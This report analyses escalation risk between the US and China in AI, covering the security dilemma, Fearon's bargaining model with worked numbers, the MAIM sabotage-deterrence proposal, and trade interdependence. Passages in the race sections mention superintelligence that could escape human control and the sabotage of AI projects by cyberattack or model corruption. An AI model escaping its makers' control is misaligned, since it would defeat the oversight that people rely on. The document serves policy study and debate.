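# Escalation Risk Between Nations That Lead in AI: Rivalry, Interdependence and Attacks on Civilian Infrastructure

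## Who leads in AI, what they share, and what escalation means

The United States and China build most of the world's strongest artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Both governments see AI as a source of military and economic power, and each worries that the other will get ahead. Yet they depend on many of the same chip factories, each needs goods that the other can withhold, and companies in each country use software from the other. Escalation risk here means the chance that a dispute between them grows more violent or draws in more places, people and systems. Other states are involved mostly as suppliers, as allies or, in Taiwan's case, as a place where a dispute might break out.

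Describing AI as a contest between nations became common in 2017. That September, Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would become "the ruler of the world". The political scientist Michael Horowitz, in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), took the remark as a sign of a belief spreading across many regions. In the summer of 2017, Greg Allen and Taniel Chan had already stated this belief more carefully in *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, a study for Harvard's Belfer Center. They argued that AI could change national security as deeply as nuclear weapons or aircraft had, and divided the stakes into military, information and economic superiority.

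Military superiority is the ability to win by force. In 2017, Allen and Chan wrote largely about robots and automated cyberattacks. By 2026 the concern had widened to include scientific research. In *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) ask when AI will speed up militarily useful science and how far it will lower the cost of cyber, chemical and biological attacks. Information superiority means understanding the situation better than a rival does. Allen and Chan also include being better at deception, since the technology that sifts intelligence can also forge audio and video. General-purpose models can now forecast world events as well, with accuracy that Pruet and colleagues put close to that of experts.

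In 2017, economic superiority meant the gains from a new industrial revolution. It can now be roughly measured by computing power. Kyle Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in one year. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned to spend about $53 billion over three years.

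Pruet and colleagues, writing at OpenAI, use headings that nearly repeat the 2017 list: force, the resources behind national power, and a state's understanding of its rivals. They are much less sure of the outcome. None of the security experts they interviewed expressed confidence in predicting it. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, told them that the military effect depends mainly on how well armed forces absorb the technology, which means a country can lead in AI models without leading in power.

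### The lead in late 2026

In early December 2026, the strongest publicly available models were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4, all from American companies. These models are closed, so customers send requests to a company's servers and don't get a copy of the model. Many Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone with enough hardware can run and alter a copy. The best of these open-weight models trail the American leaders by some months.

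Estimates of how many months China trails the United States in AI differ. Mozilla put the gap at four months in September, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned that it could reach nine. China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, put the difference in performance at about 3 percent, the smallest on record, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). These figures conflict less than they seem to, because when most models score near the top of a test, a few points can represent many months of work.

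Analysts disagree more sharply about how Chinese developers got so close. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report of November, attributed much of their apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models. The usual method is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Kyle Chan accepts that this happens on a large scale but thinks it can improve a model only so far, and he points to published Chinese research that American researchers recognize as new. If the committee is right, cutting off access to American models should widen the gap a good deal. Chan's view implies a smaller effect. China also has many laboratories that could carry on. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American champions against dozens of strong Chinese competitors.

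The two countries differ far more in computing power than in test scores. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, estimates the capacity of Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI sites in China. Cottier and Bye measured the cooling units in satellite images to work out how much heat they could remove, and therefore how much power the computers could draw. They then used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips would fill the buildings. Their estimate is the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a common yardstick, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. That is roughly 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world, and even the top of the interval is only about an eighth.

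Comparing single sites overstates the national gap in buildings and power. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count 56 gigawatts of data-center capacity in the United States and over 24 in China, a little more than two to one. Their count includes data centers of every kind, and they note that published estimates for China differ by a factor of fifteen. China's larger disadvantage is in chips. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia, though Nvidia sells to much of the world. Analysts at Epoch AI attribute the shortfall mainly to scarce high-speed memory, and estimate Nvidia's advantage in memory at 73 to 1 in 2026. They expect that gap to narrow to 11 to 1 by 2028, while Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly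 threefold to ninefold.

### Whether this is a race

American officials often call the AI competition between the US and China a race. The Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI ‘race’?* (June 2026) includes clips of Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent urging the US to keep its lead and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum saying that it "cannot lose" the AI arms race. The two guests, Kyle Chan and the former White House cyber diplomat R. David Edelman, both thought "race" was too simple a label.

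Chan objects that the two countries have different goals. American laboratories compete to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as people, while Chinese policymakers mostly want AI used in factories, hospitals and government offices. In his testimony, Chan described China as running several different races, to make models efficient, to get people to adopt them, and to build AI into machines. China's position varies among these races. Chinese models have passed American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and the Chinese company Unitree reported making more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. American companies still lead in overall model performance and in self-driving cars. An interview from the Harvard Kennedy School makes a similar case, that several contests are under way at once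 and that the spread of AI through an economy will matter more than the best test score.

Edelman objects that American politicians use talk of a race largely to justify policies after the fact, while in China the race is more deeply built into politics and economics. This seems to conflict with Chan's view that the Chinese government has little interest in reaching AGI first, but both can be true. A government may race hard to catch up and to spread a technology without caring who gets to AGI first.

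Even critics of the word "race" find it hard to avoid. A month later, in Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* (2026), Chan himself spoke of a race between the two countries and called it arguably bigger than the one between OpenAI and Anthropic. For the study of crises, what governments believe matters as well as whether the word is accurate. A government that believes in a finish line may treat second place as a defeat even if no such line exists. Its precautions may frighten the other side into taking more of its own, a pattern scholars call the security dilemma.

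### Convergence and interdependence

"Technological convergence" refers to three trends that can occur separately. One is convergence in capabilities, where rivals approach equal strength. The 3 percent gap reported in *China Daily* is an example, though that figure is flattering to China.

A technology is dual-use when both soldiers and civilians rely on it. Russia's Lancet-3 attack drone contains AI modules and other electronics from Nvidia, Intel and Analog Devices, according to Project Ploughshares' *Great Powers and the complex reality of AI innovation*. More recently, the House Homeland Security Committee devoted an annex of its November report to the Chinese military's Cyberspace Force and Zhipu, a developer whose open-weight models civilians can download anywhere.

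Domains converge when a change in one field alters the safety of another, previously separate field. Pruet and colleagues illustrate this with missile submarines, which deter a nuclear attack because an enemy cannot find them. If by 2030 AI made undersea sensing advance ten times as fast, the field would gain a century's worth of progress by 2040, before the last of twelve planned American Columbia-class submarines had gone on its first deployment. The paper does not forecast this, but the example shows how progress in a commercial laboratory could unsettle a nuclear force without anyone intending it.

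Two countries are interdependent when each would suffer real harm if its ties with the other were cut. Some of these ties are software. Edelman said on the June podcast that American companies run Chinese open models, with some discomfort, because they cost about 5 percent as much as American ones, and the House committee found such use both widespread and hard to track. Closed models give more leverage than open ones, because their owner can shut off the server, while a downloaded model keeps working after a quarrel. Edelman heard European officials at the Munich Security Conference worry about such a shutoff.

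Hardware ties the two countries together more tightly. American companies, led by Nvidia, design the leading AI chips, and TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan. TSMC relies on lithography machines, which print circuits with light, from the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the most advanced type. American and Dutch controls keep those machines out of China, so the Chinese chipmaker SMIC uses older equipment, with lower yields and higher costs. China has a near monopoly on mining and processing rare earths, metals that the electronics and defense industries need. Each of these is a chokepoint, meaning a supplier, place or network node that many depend on and that one state can close. China can also rent computing power abroad through cloud services. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the *South China Morning Post*, puts China's access to foreign cloud capacity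 at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026, about twelve times what Horinger holds, and at 2.8 million by the end of 2027. AI hardware also needs electricity, and China has the advantage there. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) reports that China's power buildout could help offset its other weaknesses, while new American power plants face long waits for a grid connection.

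### What escalation means

*Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 RAND Corporation study for the US Air Force, defines escalation as a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one side regards as significant. One side can therefore escalate without meaning to, as NATO did in Bosnia in 1995. Its planners chose cruise missiles for one target because they suited the task, but Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders, who had not faced such missiles earlier in that conflict, saw them as a major step up. A government may not even know its own thresholds. RAND's analysts doubted that American leaders could say beforehand how they would respond to the destruction of their satellites. The same doubt applies to an attack on a large AI data center, for which there is less precedent.

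Escalation is deliberate when a state chooses to escalate. In the First World War, Germany began unrestricted submarine warfare, hoping to strangle the British economy, and brought the United States into the war against it. Escalation is inadvertent when a state does something that it does not consider escalatory. As United Nations forces advanced through North Korea in late 1950, Washington considered but dismissed the possibility that China would intervene. Beijing had tried to warn the Americans, but too subtly, and did not realize that they had not understood. Chinese troops then entered the war, which continued for two more years.

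Accidental escalation comes from errors, malfunctions, or subordinates who act against their leaders' wishes. On August 24, 1940, German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force raided Berlin the next night, which contributed to Germany's decision to bomb British cities for months. In this case an accident led to deliberate retaliation, a combination that RAND's analysts think is common.

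The remedies differ. Threats may deter deliberate escalation, but they do not prevent a step that nobody recognizes as escalatory. Preventing that requires a clearer understanding of what the other side will not tolerate. Preventing accidents requires discipline, training and reliable equipment. These remedies can conflict, because forces on high alert to deter an attack have more chances to make a mistake.

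Vertical escalation makes a conflict more intense, as when the United States sent B-52 bombers against Hanoi in December 1972. Horizontal escalation makes it wider, as when Iraq fired missiles in 1991 at Israel, which was not part of the coalition fighting Iraq. *Back to the Brink*, from the Dutch strategic studies center HCSS, also counts shifts in time or domain as horizontal escalation, so a cyberattack on a port in reply to a clash at sea would qualify. The categories overlap in practice, since the same cyberattack could both intensify and widen the conflict, and the two governments might disagree about which it did.

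### The claims to test

RAND's study of escalation leaves out arms races because states in them usually have years to decide what to do. A crisis, by contrast, is a confrontation in which leaders see a threat to basic interests, little time to decide and a raised chance of war. The competition described above could run for decades without producing a crisis. The fear that it could lead to a war over AI depends on a chain of three claims.

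The first claim is that competition causes crises, because a government that fears falling behind will threaten, sabotage or attack while it still can. The second is that interdependence spreads the harm, so that an attack on a chip factory, cloud network or data center also affects hospitals, banks and countries outside the dispute. The third is that crises become wars, whether by choice, misreading or mistake. Any one of these claims could be false while the others are true. The Soviet Union and the United States went through several crises without going to war with each other, and a trade embargo can do widespread harm to civilians without a military crisis.

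## Theories of rivalry: why a contest for the lead could cause a crisis

Two governments competing for the lead in AI would both lose heavily in a war, so the competition alone does not explain why they might come close to one. Part of the explanation is the security dilemma. The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the best-known account of it in 1978. James Fearon, also a political scientist, described how states can fail to reach a deal that would benefit them both, either because they hide what they know or because a rising power cannot commit to behaving well later. Much recent writing on an AI race builds on their work.

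### The security dilemma

Suppose a state buys missiles to protect itself. Its neighbor can see the missiles but not the motive, so it plans for an attack and buys missiles too. The first state knows it meant no harm, so it takes the neighbor's purchase as a sign of hostility and buys more. Both have now spent heavily and are in more danger than before, although neither wanted a war. In Jervis's account, this dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. A state in that position may lose everything by waiting, so even a peaceful government has a reason to strike early.

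Defensive AI is hard to tell from offensive AI, because a model that finds the flaws in its owner's software can also find them in a rival's. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a set of essays commissioned by RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, returns to this problem several times. Sarah Kreps points out that nuclear rivals could at least count each other's missiles, whereas progress in AI takes place in datasets, private code and computing clusters, which outsiders struggle to assess. Private companies also lead the work, so a foreign government may mistake one company's commercial gamble for national policy.

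It is much less clear that AI makes attack easier than defense. In the same volume, Fearon guesses that AI will favor the defender in conventional war, because attackers have to cross open ground under better-aimed fire. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites analysts who expect AI to favor attackers, for instance because it could help them invent new biological weapons.

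The greatest military fear is of a disarming first strike. Nuclear-armed states are fairly safe from each other because each could retaliate after an attack. Superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental work, might find every submarine and mobile launcher and shoot down any missiles that survived the first strike. Its owner could then attack without fearing retaliation. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, note that in 1990 Washington and Moscow agreed to give priority to weapons that could survive a first strike, so that neither side would have a reason to launch one. A rival would see an AI project that could take away its ability to retaliate as a threat to its existence, whatever the project's owners intended. Some American advocates of racing have given rivals more reason for this fear. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in 2024 that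 a coalition of democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", which might lead to an "eternal 1991".

### Why states fight when a deal would cost less

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asked why states sometimes fail to find a peaceful settlement that both would prefer to war. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100. State A has a 60 percent chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 10 in the fighting, whoever won. A can expect 50 from fighting and B can expect 30, so both would do better with any peaceful split that gave A between 50 and 70. Since fighting destroys value, such a split always exists when both sides agree on the odds.

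One reason is private information. Suppose A has a secret weapon and puts its chances of winning at 80 percent, while B, unaware of the weapon, puts A's chances at 50 percent. A will now accept no less than 70 percent of what is in dispute, and B will concede no more than 60 percent. The gap would close if A could convince B that the weapon exists, but a weak state would make the same claim, so B has little reason to believe A. Proving it may also destroy the advantage, because a cyber weapon usually works through a flaw that the victim can repair once it knows where to look.

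AI makes disagreements of this kind more likely. Rendall and colleagues note that AI capabilities can't be counted the way planes can, and that tests of them are often imprecise or wrong. Two governments could examine the same models and disagree about who was stronger. Hidden intrusions make this worse, because a government may enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival has already broken into its systems, and both may then expect to win. Fearon describes an opposing effect. A government that suspects intruders in its own networks will have less confidence in any complicated military operation, and if both sides are about equally unsure, this could make war slightly less likely. Both effects can occur, because leaders become cautious only about intrusions they suspect.

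Another reason is the commitment problem, which can cause a war even when both sides are fully informed. A state that is about to become much stronger may sincerely promise not to exploit its strength, but nobody can make it keep the promise once it is stronger. A declining state that foresees this may prefer to fight while its chances are still good.

Ordinary economic growth shifts power slowly enough for governments to adjust, but AI could change that. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers cited by Rendall and colleagues, more than half of respondents saw at least a 50% chance that, once AI outperformed people at most tasks, technological progress would become more than ten times as fast within five years. A government that expects its rival to grow that quickly has good reason to discount any promises the rival makes beforehand. Its fear doesn't have to be about a particular weapon, because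 a much larger economy can pay for many kinds.

### A preventive attack in numbers

A simple model shows when the commitment problem leads to a preventive attack, meaning an attack to stop a rival from becoming stronger. Two states compete over a stake that yields 1 a year. Each state values a payoff next year at 0.9 times the same payoff this year, so holding the whole stake forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10. The declining state would win a war fought today with probability 0.6, but one fought next year with probability 0.4. A war permanently decides who holds the stake.

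Suppose a war would do the declining side damage worth 1, whether it wins or loses. If it attacks now, it can expect 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5. If it waits, the most it can get this year is the whole yield, 1. From next year on, the rising side needs to offer only as much as the declining side could expect from a war, which would then be 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 3. Discounted to today, that is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. Peace is therefore worth at most 3.7 to the declining side, less than the 5 it expects from attacking now, so it attacks.

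The rising side would often prefer to prevent this. To make peace worth 5 to the declining side, it would have to hand over the whole yield this year and then a share worth about 4.4 from next year on. But when next year came, it would need to give only 3. The declining side knows this, so it does not believe the offer.

| Cost of war to the declining side | Its chance of winning next year | Value of attacking now | Value of peace | Choice |
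|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 5 | 3.7 | Attack |
| 6 | 0.4 | 0 | 1 | Wait |
| 1 | 0.55 | 5 | 5.05 | Wait |

If war costs 6, attacking now is worth 0.6 × 10 − 6 = 0. Fighting next year would be worth less than nothing, so the declining side would not fight then, and the rising side would not need to offer it anything. Waiting still gives the declining side this year's yield of 1, so it waits. With these odds, the choice changes when the cost reaches 5, or half the whole stake. The last row of the table shows a slower shift, in which the declining side's chances fall only to 0.55 and peace is very slightly better even when war costs little. Fast changes are more dangerous than large ones that take decades, which is why forecasts of an AI-driven surge in growth matter so much to this debate.

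In a nuclear war, the United States and China would each lose far more than almost anything they could win, so on this logic neither should start one to stop the other's AI program. Sabotage can be tempting even when nuclear weapons deter open war, because the saboteur faces war only if the victim finds out who did it and responds with war. If the chance of that were one in twenty, a war with a loss of 6 would add only 0.3 to the expected loss from sabotage. Slowing the rival would then need to be worth only about a third of one year's yield to justify the sabotage.

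The model omits allies, domestic politics and the trade that both sides would lose. It assumes that both sides know the odds exactly, whereas a government considering an attack on an AI project would have to guess how good the project was and what it would lead to. In the model, war settles the stake for good, but a strike on data centers might gain only a year or two. The model also doesn't allow the declining side to steal the technology, copy it or catch up. Finally, it assumes that a state unwilling to fight keeps nothing from next year on, which is too pessimistic for nuclear powers, because each can make it very dangerous for the other to take anything vital.

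### Whether nuclear weapons would still deter

Fearon doubts that AGI would produce the kind of shift that is dangerous under his 1995 theory. In his 2025 essay he argues that nuclear weapons changed what it means to be strong, because they let a state destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has a tiny economy, less than half of South Korea's population and about 7 percent of America's. Before 1945 a determined great power could have overrun such a country unless another great power protected it. Now its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. If that is right, even an enormous AI-driven boom would not enable one nuclear power to conquer another.

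Fearon compares conflict between great powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win. Conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by running a greater risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more about the issue can outbid a side with a bigger army.

AGI would change this only if it enabled a first strike that destroyed nearly all of an opponent's weapons, or a defense that stopped nearly all of them. Fearon thinks both unlikely. A disarming strike would need thousands of steps to go right at once, and nobody could rehearse it in full. The defender could add decoys, move its launchers at random and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. Even if AI made missile submarines easy to find in the oceans, they could hide in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, out of reach of the ships and aircraft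 that hunt them. A state facing a perfect missile defense could smuggle bombs into the other country instead.

These arguments are strong against the idea that a leader could be confident of success, and a leader would need a great deal of confidence to order such an attack. They are weaker on the years of adjustment, because Fearon accepts that AGI might make existing nuclear forces less secure and that the scramble to make them secure again could itself be dangerous. Rendall and colleagues suggest, more generally, that people trying to work out whether superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent may be like gorillas trying to work out how humans might defeat them. This is a reason not to be certain that Fearon is right, but it doesn't show how likely he is to be wrong.

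RAND's Karl Mueller focuses on what leaders think AGI can do rather than what it can do. In Mueller's account, an AI race leads to war only if it gives some government a motive to attack and that government decides that attacking is worth the risk. Both the motive and the decision depend on expectations. A first strike that would fail can still cause a war if a rival expects it to work, and a real danger may provoke no one if leaders dismiss it as science fiction. Mueller's position is compatible with Fearon's, because Fearon may be right about the weapons while governments act on a different belief.

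### When a preventive attack is likely

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, another RAND study, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three scenarios in which the prospect of AGI might tempt a state to attack. They concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They used four variables, quoted in the AI research newsletter Import AI: the kind of shift in power a state expects, how well an attack would work, what the state would lose by attacking, and how inevitable a conflict with the rival seems. The first three correspond to numbers in the worked example, and the fourth is close to the example's assumption that the rising side will exploit its strength.

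The odds of an attack are highest, in their analysis, when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and especially when they also expect rapid change and a lasting lead for the first state. Advisers who persuade leaders that AGI will be immensely powerful may therefore help them prepare for it, but they also strengthen the motive to attack. Mueller advises the leading country not to exaggerate AGI's military potential, but he doubts that Washington could manage this, because AI companies are more widely heard and have an interest in attracting investment.

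Burdette and Demelash also found that an attack is more likely when a state wants to keep a monopoly on AGI than when it wants to prevent a rival from gaining one, a conclusion they retained in a later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Most discussion assumes the reverse, that a desperate China would attack a United States on the verge of success. In the bargaining model, the leader might be the greater danger because a state that has just acquired AGI is at the height of its relative power and expects to lose some of it when its rival catches up. Its new capabilities may also make an attack easier and more effective. A state that is behind has weaker tools and may not be sure that the leader's project will succeed.

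China may also see no point in attacking. Mueller suggests that its leaders could let the Americans get to AGI first, steal the results and then try to put the technology to better use. An attack on American laboratories would spoil this plan. The plan would also fit Chinese policy, which Kyle Chan thinks puts wide adoption of AI ahead of AGI.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that the temptation to sabotage rivals' AI projects might keep the peace. They argued that no great power will allow a rival to gain a decisive advantage through AI, and that large AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage. Any state that makes a bid for dominance should therefore expect its rivals to disable the project, which should deter it from trying. They called this situation mutual assured AI malfunction, or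 MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and argued that the great powers are already in it.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a ladder of such measures, from cyberattacks and the corruption of models to the destruction of data centers or chip supply chains. If the threat works, governments police themselves and nobody has to carry it out. In an ordinary race, each side speeds up in response to the other, but under MAIM both would slow down, as *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, points out.

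The idea is attractive because a state can threaten sabotage more credibly than nuclear war, since sabotage would harm the saboteur much less. The lower stakes may also make it a weaker deterrent. Losing an AI project is painful but survivable, and a state that is close to success may decide to take the chance. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), criticizes the proposal. Mueller draws on it to make a related point about retaliation in kind, which is that a state losing the race might gladly let its own AI program suffer if the leader's more valuable one suffered too.

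A rival's progress in AI is harder to detect than its missiles were. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* doubts that intelligence about this progress would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), is more optimistic about what spies can learn. It expects China to watch American projects closely and doubts that American security is good enough to stop it. Katzke and Futerman add that energy use, construction, supply chains and the movements of researchers would all reveal a large project. These replies show that a rival could probably find a project, but not that it could tell how near the project was to success, because satellite images of cooling units don't measure what a model can do. IAPS also notes that many influential people in China doubt that today's language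 models will lead to superintelligence. If they are wrong, China might not recognize the decisive project even while watching it.

The objection about attribution is that the victim may not know whether it was sabotaged, or by whom. If a training run fails, engineers may be unable to tell an attack from a bug, and a government that does not know it has been sabotaged learns no lesson from it. A government that suspects sabotage but cannot prove it may retaliate against the wrong country. Mueller notes that the attacks that are easiest to conceal tend to do limited damage, which lowers the stakes of a mistaken attribution. A saboteur who wants to stop a project altogether may therefore have to use an attack that the victim will notice and can trace.

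Critics also object that there is no obvious red line. AI improves continuously, so no single event would mark a threshold as a nuclear test does for a bomb program. A government could make its threat more credible by announcing a threshold, but Mueller warns that an opponent can then safely go right up to it. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, offers a partial answer. If states first agreed on safety and security standards, a government could threaten to respond to a known violation instead of acting on its own guess about the future. But the United States and China have not yet agreed on such standards, and Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the same volume, doubt that traditional arms control suits AI.

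Dispersed computing makes the threat harder to carry out. According to *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. The usual reply is that the most advanced projects still depend on very large, visible clusters of chips. Katzke and Futerman add that tight security would tend to concentrate a project in fewer places, making it easier to destroy in one attack. Even then, the two countries would not be equally vulnerable. Mueller thinks the size and variety of American AI infrastructure already make it hard to attack effectively. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* holds that stability requires enough visibility and enough means of sabotage on each side.

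Better defenses could make MAIM less stable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if projects became very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, MAIM would rest on the threat of missile attack alone, which they consider dangerously unstable. Proponents have suggested deliberately leaving AI infrastructure vulnerable to reassure rivals, but private companies own most of this infrastructure in the United States and have their own reasons to protect it. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend nearly the opposite of deliberate vulnerability. They would make American AI infrastructure more resilient and prepare to counter new AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it. This should make attacking the United States less rewarding, but it would do little to reassure a rival that feared American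 superintelligence.

### Whether speed makes a crisis likelier

Kreps thinks the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when governments know that something important is coming but cannot tell how close their rivals are. Faster development would shorten this period and give them fewer chances to misjudge each other. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between Washington and Moscow contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She argues that AGI, once it exists, could help leaders foresee how a blockade or sanctions might escalate, and that rivals would be less likely to misread each other if they used simulations with similar assumptions.

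Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger. Companies in a hurry cut corners, and he points out that external testers, who often had months with a new model a couple of years earlier, were getting days or weeks by 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each stated in their safety policies that they might relax safeguards if competitors did. He expects governments to behave in much the same way when they bring AI into their armed forces. One possible result is accidental escalation through a "flash war", in which automated systems on the two sides react to each other faster than people can intervene, as trading programs did in the stock market's flash crash of 2010. Brundage also thinks rapid progress makes preventive war more likely. Cold War governments had years to develop hotlines and a shared understanding of deterrence, whereas the balance in AI can change within weeks or months.

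Part of their disagreement comes from their forecasts. Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, which would make the ambiguous period very long. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is right, the ambiguous period will be short whether or not anyone hurries, and hurrying would gain less.

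Kreps's argument for speed assumes that rivals can see published test results, the scale of each other's computing and other signs of progress. She concedes that a state sharing this information while its rival stays secret may put itself at a disadvantage. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to encourage secrecy. If they are right, a race would remove the condition that makes speed helpful in Kreps's account. Her historical example is also ambiguous, because the two superpowers were building nuclear weapons very quickly in those same years. The crises of that period fit Brundage's explanation about as well as hers.

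### A race that defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions used to justify a race to superintelligence are reasons not to race. Those assumptions are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. If both are true, China would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack it. The United States could avoid this danger only if China had not noticed the importance of superintelligence, the project stayed secret, or China expected to win. In the first case, the United States has no rival to race against. A project of this size is unlikely to stay secret. And if China expects to win, the race is close, which leaves the United States no spare time for safety.

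Espionage also presents the United States with a dilemma. Its lead will shrink if China can steal the results of American AI work, but preventing the theft gives China more reason to attack.

Winning would bring its own dangers. An AI able to defeat the world's armies would be a catastrophe if its makers lost control of it, and progress fast enough to create such an advantage would leave little time to learn how to control the AI. Even if its makers kept control, the few people in charge would gain enormous power over their fellow citizens, which would threaten the democracy they meant to defend.

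Katzke and Futerman conclude that the contest is a trust dilemma, a game in which each side would rather hold back as long as the other does. In their illustration, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is greater than one in nine. RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* describes how the fear of handing a rival a decisive edge could instead create a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both held back.

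Which of the two games applies depends mostly on what a lone racer expects. If winning alone would bring war, a loss of control or the end of self-government, Katzke and Futerman's low payoff of 2 makes sense. If a government thinks it can avoid all of these, its payoff for winning may rise above 10, and then the government will race even against a rival that holds back. Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which a government races without hope of conquest. Suppose Washington sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, but a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If it regards both outcomes as equally bad, it goes ahead. Their argument is therefore strongest against people who think superintelligence will be both overwhelming and hard to control, and weaker against a government that is confident in its own engineers.

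Rendall and colleagues also warn that the United States could lose the race, that the race could cause a war, and that AI could escape human control. They are less certain about war than Katzke and Futerman. Leaders may not take superintelligence seriously enough to fight over it, cyberattacks may not be able to stop a project, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over research that looks harmless. Yet the United States risked nuclear war in 1962 over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and clear signs that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself might alarm a government as much. Rendall and colleagues also think that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war.

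Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, and they note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, which a government committed to such a race would be unlikely to do. But if American officials keep describing a race, Beijing may conclude that it has to join one. Rendall and colleagues recommend that each country share what it learns about keeping AI under control, even without a treaty. They point out that during the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, the locks that hinder unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon.

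## Theories of interdependence: restraint, leverage and shared systems

The bargaining model of preventive war leaves out the trade that two rivals would lose by fighting. For the United States and China, that loss would be large and would include the chips and minerals that AI depends on. Scholars have argued since the 1850s about whether such ties keep states at peace. More recently, they have asked how a state can use these ties as weapons, and how a conflict would affect everyone else who relies on the same networks.

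### Trade as a restraint and as a weakness

Liberals argue that a state that gains from trade should avoid war because war would end those gains. Richard Cobden, a British campaigner for free trade, made this argument popular in the 1850s. Norman Angell restated it shortly before the First World War and again in 1933, calling war "commercially suicidal". He kept this view after the war because he had argued that war was futile, not impossible. Later liberals such as Richard Rosecrance likewise blamed the war on leaders who did not understand how much they would lose. The political scientist Dale Copeland (1996), in *Economic Interdependence and War*, objects that this defense can explain away any war between close trading partners.

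If the liberals are right, Washington and Beijing will be careful as long as each economy earns a good deal from the other, and cutting the ties would remove a reason for care. The events of 2025 partly fit. Tariffs and export controls escalated on both sides in April, and the two governments then spent the summer negotiating a way down, according to the Asia Society's *Can the United States and China Find a New Equilibrium on Trade and Technology?*

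Realists draw the opposite conclusion, because no world government protects states from one another. A rival that supplies a state's oil or chips can blackmail it, so the state will try either to control the source or to do without it. The amount a country spends on an import is a poor guide to this danger, since oil may be a small part of the import bill and most modern economies would still collapse without it. Realists would therefore expect both AI leaders to build their own supplies even at great expense, as China is doing with chips. They would also expect control of Taiwan's chip factories to look more valuable as AI becomes more important.

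Liberals expect the more dependent state to be more cautious because it has more to lose, while realists expect it to be more likely to attack because it has a stronger reason to escape its dependence.

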